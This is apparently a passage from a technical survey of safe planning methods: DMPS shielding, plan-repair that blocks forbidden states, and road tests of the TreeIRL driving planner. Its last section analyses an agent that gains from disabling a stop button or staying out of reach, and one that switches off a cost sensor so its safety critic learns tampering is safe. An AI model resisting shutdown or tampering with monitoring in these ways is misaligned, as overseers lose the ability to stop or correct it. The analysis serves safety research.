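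Such a shield often gets in the way of the task, because braking does not bring the agent any closer to its goal. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let a planner look for a better way out. Their method, DMPS, searches for the *n* actions with the highest value of

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

on condition that every state along the way is recoverable. Q is the agent's learned value function. If the search finds no such plan, the backup policy takes over. A poor search or an inflated value can therefore make the agent slow or send it the wrong way, but it can't make the agent leave the recoverable states.

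According to the main theorem about DMPS, the reward lost through imperfect recovery shrinks in proportion to γⁿ as the planning horizon *n* grows, provided that the search has unlimited samples. Safety comes from the separate check and does not depend on this theorem.

Banerjee and colleagues tested DMPS on 13 simulated tasks, eight of them with moving obstacles. On these eight, its shield intervened an average of about 21 times per episode, against 90 for ordinary model predictive shielding. In the hardest task for one type of robot, where it had to pass through gaps in two rotating walls, the average return was 13.0 with DMPS and −0.9 with the ordinary shield. Three methods that only penalised or limited collisions during training had collisions in most of the eight tasks, and their average returns were never positive.

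Planning took about 0.4 seconds whenever the shield intervened, with unoptimised code and a five-step horizon. That would be too slow for many real vehicles, though optimising the code would help.

Both SafeRTS and DMPS assume a perfect deterministic model. Suppose a car travels at 5 cells per step and, according to its model, can slow down by 1 each step. It would then need 10 cells to stop, so it could stop before a wall 15 cells away. If the real brakes are half as strong, the car needs 22.5 cells and hits the wall. The check would have approved every move until the crash became unavoidable. Banerjee and colleagues expect that DMPS can be extended to random outcomes, as others have done for ordinary model predictive shielding, but they did not test this.

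### Removing the dangerous plans

Pozanco and colleagues (2026) change the rules of the system so that no planner can reach a forbidden state. One of their examples is an approval process in which an application should never be both approved and escalated for further review. Under the original rules, a planner can reach that state by submitting the application, escalating it and then approving it directly. One repair allows direct approval only for clients already marked as safe.

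Their programs look for the smallest set of such changes that makes the forbidden state unreachable. The most thorough one lists every plan that leads there and calculates the fewest changes that block them all. This often took too much time or memory, so they also tried listing only ten plans. On 50 of 90 test problems, the resulting changes blocked those ten plans but left others open. MCTS over possible changes had no advantage over simpler searches. The only method that succeeded on all 90 problems used no search. It picked one condition that the forbidden state requires and removed that condition from the results of every action that could produce it. This usually made more changes than necessary.

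This guarantee applies to any planner, regardless of its objective or the strength of its search, as long as the real system enforces the new rules. Office software can enforce such rules, but a robot's designer cannot change what happens when the robot hits a wall. The repairs can also be too drastic. In a block-stacking problem, one program allowed an action only when a block was standing on itself, which made the action unusable.

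### A planner tested on public roads

TreeIRL, a planner for self-driving cars, combines search and learning without a formal guarantee. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe it as the first planner based on MCTS to drive on public roads. The search controls only the car's speed along its lane. It looks up to eight seconds ahead, choosing among five rates of change in acceleration every half second. After 400 simulations, it passes 100 promising trajectories to a network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving, which picks the most human-like one.

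The search uses no learned policy or value function, though a separate network predicts where other vehicles will go. Rollouts with a learned policy took more than half a second per decision, while rollouts with a simple rule for following the car ahead took about 10 milliseconds, which let the car replan ten times a second.

Tomov and colleagues compared four planners in Las Vegas, each with a safety driver. DriveIRL uses the same kind of scoring network but chooses from a fixed set of trajectories. DriveIRL-Safe first removes trajectories that are likely to cause a collision.

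| Planner | Miles driven autonomously | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS alone | 115.8 | 15 | 7.7 |
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 45 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 87.9 | 13 | 6.8 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 15 | 17.9 |

The results show that such a planner can run fast enough for a real car and that safety drivers took over less often than with the alternatives. If takeovers are independent, the takeover rate with MCTS alone is about 1.1 to 4.8 times the rate with TreeIRL (95% confidence interval). Takeovers also depend on the driver's judgment, and later simulations showed that many were not needed to prevent a collision. TreeIRL had no takeovers for cars cutting in, but over 268 miles this shows only that the true rate is probably below one per 90 miles. The distance is far too short to estimate how often the car would crash without a safety driver.

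In simulation, TreeIRL collided in 19% of 134 difficult cases in which another car cut in, compared with 31% for MCTS alone and 16% for DriveIRL-Safe. The other cars replayed recorded traffic and did not react to the planner. The planner's own model has the same limitation because it treats other drivers' predicted paths as fixed.

TreeIRL's search penalises collisions, but nothing in the system forbids them. Half a second of overlap with the car ahead at a speed difference of 1 metre per second receives the same penalty as driving 10 metres per second below the speed limit for five seconds. The scoring network then makes the final choice based on resemblance to human driving. In DMPS, a fixed check can reject the action a learned policy proposes. TreeIRL reverses this order, so an error in the scoring network can directly determine what the car does.

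### Physical limits and incentives

None of these methods proves that an agent has no incentive to cause harm. The guarantees for Levin search and the bounded searches cover effort and solution quality. The cost limits and shields address physical events, such as running out of energy or hitting a wall, but don't change the agent's reasons for choosing a plan.

In the stop-button example, a value network trained on real experience gave higher values to states with a disabled button. DMPS also uses a learned value function at the end of its search. If the designer lists "button disabled" as an unsafe state, the shield can block any action that the model predicts will disable the button. But the planner still gains from not being stopped, so it may choose a permitted plan that makes being stopped less likely, such as working where nobody can reach the button. The designer would have to anticipate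 each such plan and add it to the list.

Current-reward planning and Holtman's planning world remove the gain itself, but a learned leaf value can bring it back. A shield depends only on its list of unsafe states and its model, so leaf values do not affect it. An agent could combine a shield with either planning method, so that a mistake in one would not necessarily defeat the other. Both could still fail together if they shared a world model that wrongly predicted an action's effect on the button.

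A learned safety critic is more vulnerable to sensor tampering than a fixed check. If an agent can switch off the sensor that records costs, the training data will show low costs afterwards. The critic will then learn that switching off the sensor is safe, and C-MCTS will keep that branch in its tree. This follows from how the critic learns, but Parthasarathy and colleagues did not test it because the agent could not affect how costs were recorded in their tasks.
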